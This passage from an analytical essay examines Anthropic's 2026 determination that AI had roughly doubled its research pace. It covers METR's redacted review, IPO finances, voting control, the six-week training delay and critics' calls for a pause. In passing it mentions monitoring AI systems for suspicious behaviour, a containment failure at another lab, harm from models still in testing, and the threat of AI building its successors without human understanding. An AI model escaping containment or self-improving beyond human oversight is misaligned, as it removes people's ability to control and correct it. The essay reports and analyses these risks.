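| Record critical development work, and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems | No |
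| Carry out ambitious security research | No |
| Assess models' alignment systematically, by studying their internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour | No |
| Become better at finding jailbreaks than everyone in its established bug bounties combined | No, and Anthropic had reported success in October |
| Describe progress and findings in Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | No, since the executives have normally decided before the review appears |
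| Show that it has contained the catastrophic risk, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Yes, but only while it has a clear lead |
| Match its competitors' precautions, if there is strong evidence that all the relevant ones are careful | Yes, but one careless competitor cancels the duty |

Only the last two duties can stop anything, and neither seems to have applied in November. Anthropic would have struggled to show that no competitor was close. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had just credited self-improving AI for the latest gains in its Gemini models.

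Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more. The rule that can require outside review covers reports on a model above the threshold. Anthropic has not named such a model, so it is unclear whether the rule has taken effect.

The determination is also some evidence for Karnofsky's argument in February that a company will be more honest about its thresholds if honesty doesn't force it to stop. Anthropic declared this threshold met based on a forecast, before any of its models had clearly reached it. It is hard to imagine the company doing so if the next step would have been a pause of unknown length.

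Securities law may explain the candour equally well. In the United States, buyers in a public offering can sue over materially misleading statements in the prospectus. Anthropic and some existing holders offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November. If a misleading statement about the threshold had later reduced a $74 share price by a tenth, the buyers could together have claimed about $6 billion, whereas the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

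Investors therefore had stronger legal grounds than California to challenge what Anthropic said about its own threshold. But liability to investors only punishes concealment. It gives a company good reason to warn them that its research may become hard to control, but doesn't push it to slow the research down after the warning.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR had been examining the same question from inside Anthropic. The company let METR's researchers interview staff and, from mid-August to late October, gave them internal data, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

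One of two reports published on 5 November was METR's review of the August Risk Report. METR judged the catastrophic risk to be low but thought Anthropic had plausibly met the threshold by mid-July, almost four months before the company announced it.

The disagreement was over a small difference. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. It was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

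In Anthropic's earlier example, a year at double the pace is equivalent to an 81-fold increase in computing power. A year at 1.97 times the pace would be equivalent to about a 76-fold increase, and nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. "Less than 2" was a fair description of the central estimate, but readers of the public version would have thought the company was further from its threshold than it was. METR didn't claim that Anthropic's answer was wrong, and most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the threshold hadn't been met by July.

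More broadly, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain due to AI. The policy's threshold is slightly different. It compares the current pace with the best pace before AI contributed much, which may not be the pace of a year ago, and it covers AI's abilities generally, not just well-specified tasks.

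Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's reports before publication, but METR could disclose the removal and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, on which Anthropic would base its determination five days later. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

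That is a reasonable concern, since publishing the best methods for speeding up AI research would help others speed it up. Withholding them also protects the company's trade secrets, and an outsider can't tell which motive lay behind a particular cut.

The terms of METR's reviews changed a lot in a few weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's earlier assessment of another part of the August report, was based only on the report's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it removed nothing. By November METR had far more access and no longer mentioned a veto, but it could show the public much less of what it had seen. Anthropic could not stop METR from disclosing that limit. Whether the evaluator could publish was what mattered in the earlier example of a skipped test,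 and METR could publish its main conclusions about risk even when they embarrassed the company.

### Revenue, commitments and warnings to investors

Anthropic had $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to computing power that the company bought at short notice. The amended prospectus also listed $895.4 billion in commitments to buy or lease computing power, about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

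In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. By one measure it has done so. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. That would cover a six-week delay many times over, but only about 15 percent of its computing commitments. Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to keep growing quickly for years, and a long pause would threaten that growth.

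Anthropic also warned investors that, as it uses its Claude models to speed up its research, parts of that work might become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". But in Mowshowitz's reading of the original filing, the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve this. Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company.

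### Who can outvote whom

The company went public under an unusual voting structure. The seven founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, hold a single special share through a jointly held company. This share gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters but no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic designed as a check by people without a financial stake, elects four of the seven directors. The founders have enough votes to choose the other three.

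Outside shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to release a model, however many of them want it. In this respect the company is better protected against amoral drift than an ordinary public company, because no bidder can buy control of it from scattered shareholders. The founders' voting power also doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares they own. They could sell most of their stock, so that a pause would cost them much less, and still control the vote.

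The trust's directors could overrule Amodei on a release or dismiss him. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees, voting together, can override the trust. Employees other than the founders have a separate class of shares that votes only on a limited set of matters.

This arrangement leaves the trust's "failsafe" with people who work at the company rather than with public investors. Employees understand the models better than a pension fund does, and many joined because they cared about safety. But they are also what *Amoral Drift* calls superstakeholders, and OpenAI's employees made their board back down in 2023 without a formal vote.

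### Does caution cost Anthropic money?

Fixed costs make delay expensive. Suppose the invented company's new model would bring in 50 and cost 20 to run, for a profit of 30. If the company can avoid the running costs during a pause, it loses the 30. If it has already signed leases for the computers, it pays the 20 either way and loses the full 50. After subtracting the 8 in harm to itself that a pause avoids and the 5 in reputation that breaking its promise costs, the fine needed to make it pause rises from 17 to 37. A decision-maker who feels a fraction w of the loss will now pause only if

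−50w + 8 > −5, or w < 0.26,

compared with 0.43 before. Anthropic's leases should have a similar effect on anyone there who owns shares.

Fast growth raises the cost further. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue about 45 percent above the second quarter's. At that rate, a company that falls six weeks behind has about 16 percent less revenue at any given date than it would have had. That is an upper limit, since existing models keep selling and some growth doesn't depend on new ones.

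Amodei argues that safety is also good for business. In his second essay, published on 30 November, he writes that customers and the media sometimes put pressure on rivals, as do recruits who say why they chose Anthropic. He writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. His examples include holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away companies controlled from China, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*.

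If those decisions were expensive, they show that the company will sometimes pay for caution, but not that caution is profitable. The evidence on recruitment also has a weakness. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so rivals may overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

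Both effects are probably real, but they operate over different periods. A well-publicized delay of a few weeks earns a company a reputation for caution at little expense. In a longer pause, the company keeps paying for computing power, while its reputation probably doesn't keep improving each month. Anthropic could well profit from a six-week delay and lose heavily from a year-long one.

### What Anthropic held back on 30 November

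Amodei announced several restraints in the same essay, twenty days after the threshold determination and less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. News reports often conflated two of them. For example, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) led with the release, but the six-week delay applies to the start of training.

| Restraint | What it covers | What it leaves free |
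|---|---|---|
| Training delay of at least six weeks | Pretraining, the long first stage of training, of the next generation of models, moved from November to January | Research on how to build those models, and work on existing ones |
| Pause in general release | New frontier models, until the classifiers that detect misuse improve | Models already on sale, use by Anthropic's own staff and, on the wording, access for selected customers |
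| 14-day wait | Using a newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable | Other uses of that model, and capability research with older models |

Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which suggests that the search was thorough but that the systems had been poorly secured. The transfers may be the most durable of these measures, because a company can resume a training run in a day but would need longer to rebuild a team.

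Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said he would extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (Lotz, 2026; Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay is therefore a better sign of a company's intentions than OpenAI's September pause, which followed a containment failure.

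None of these restraints came from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy did not require a delay once the threshold was met, but management chose to delay anyway. The policy text had not changed since July, so Anthropic could end the restraints without amending it or asking the board to approve a change. Amodei called the restraints first steps that he hoped to formalize over time.

Outsiders could check some of the restraints more easily than others. Customers will notice if Anthropic releases a new frontier model to everyone, but they can't judge whether its classifiers have improved enough. The 14-day wait is even harder to verify, because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and engineers often write code that is useful for both a safety project and the next training run. The outside evaluators who have begun working inside the company could monitor the wait, if that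 is part of their job.

### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

Amodei wants Congress to impose a much longer wait of the same kind on every frontier company. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without people taking part or understanding the result. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that it would be dangerous for any company to do it.

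Each company loses less by waiting if its competitors must wait too. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader that slows down alone can lose its place, whereas a rule that slows every team equally leaves the order unchanged. That explains why Anthropic asked for a legally required wait of up to 90 days but committed to only 14 days on its own. In October, Mowshowitz had understood the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would do nothing alone to pace its development except host outside evaluators, so even 14 days went slightly further.

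The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated what the measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
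| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The group stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. They also rest on the generous assumption that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement in a model. The later milestone moves further because the wait recurs with each new model.

By contrast, Lifland expects the six-week training delay to put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so they should start in January with better methods than they had in November.

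Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. His claim is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because the delay can set Anthropic back substantially in the race and still postpone the danger very little. That makes it an inefficient safety measure. A longer wait before using new models for research might have postponed the danger more while setting Anthropic back less.

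The rest of Amodei's proposed law addresses gaps in the company's own policy. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test the models, and the government could block both commercial releases and internal training. Version 3.4 of the policy gives no one outside Anthropic that power. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they complied with the law.

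### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened on 30 November, Nolan reported. This is weak evidence that safety pays, because it covers one morning's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks. Weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI could also have moved the price by themselves. A proper test would at least compare the shares with those of other AI companies that morning and follow them for longer than a few hours.

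Investors could also have welcomed the news for reasons unrelated to safety. Some may have feared a longer halt, and others may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was very powerful. A law that slowed every company equally might suit a company already near the front.

The rise does count against the simplest excuse for never pausing, which is that investors would punish a pause at once. They didn't punish a six-week delay during which existing products stayed on sale. That doesn't show how they would react to a year-long delay, with the leases still to pay.

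### Critics who wanted a stop

Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction and supported its proposals for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. But the AI Futures Project thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

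The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher. After the September essay, he compared AI companies to drivers in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. Once he saw the actual numbers, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 85 would have been more accurate. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He considered even that optimistic, and Lifland's median of about four weeks for the later milestone suggests he was right.

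Häggström's main objection is moral. He argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. Amodei answers that stopping is "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

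The last sentence is the closest thing Anthropic now has to an unconditional promise to pause. It depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe, and they run a business that has to pay for $895 billion of computing power. Unlike the old policy, it doesn't name test results that should change their minds.

Safety advocates were also divided. Some wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to stop on their own and use the halt to warn the public. The writer Scott Alexander argued against this, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defended the idea in replies. Days before the listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned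 from the company in September, spoke to them.

On 24 November, Axios reported that many current employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Axios didn't say what share of staff held this view. It also reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority over to superintelligent systems safely instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

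Employees at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. That is right, since much of the harm that summer came from models still in testing. But it also means that a pause in general release has limited effect, because a model that customers can't buy can still speed up Anthropic's research once its 14 days are over.
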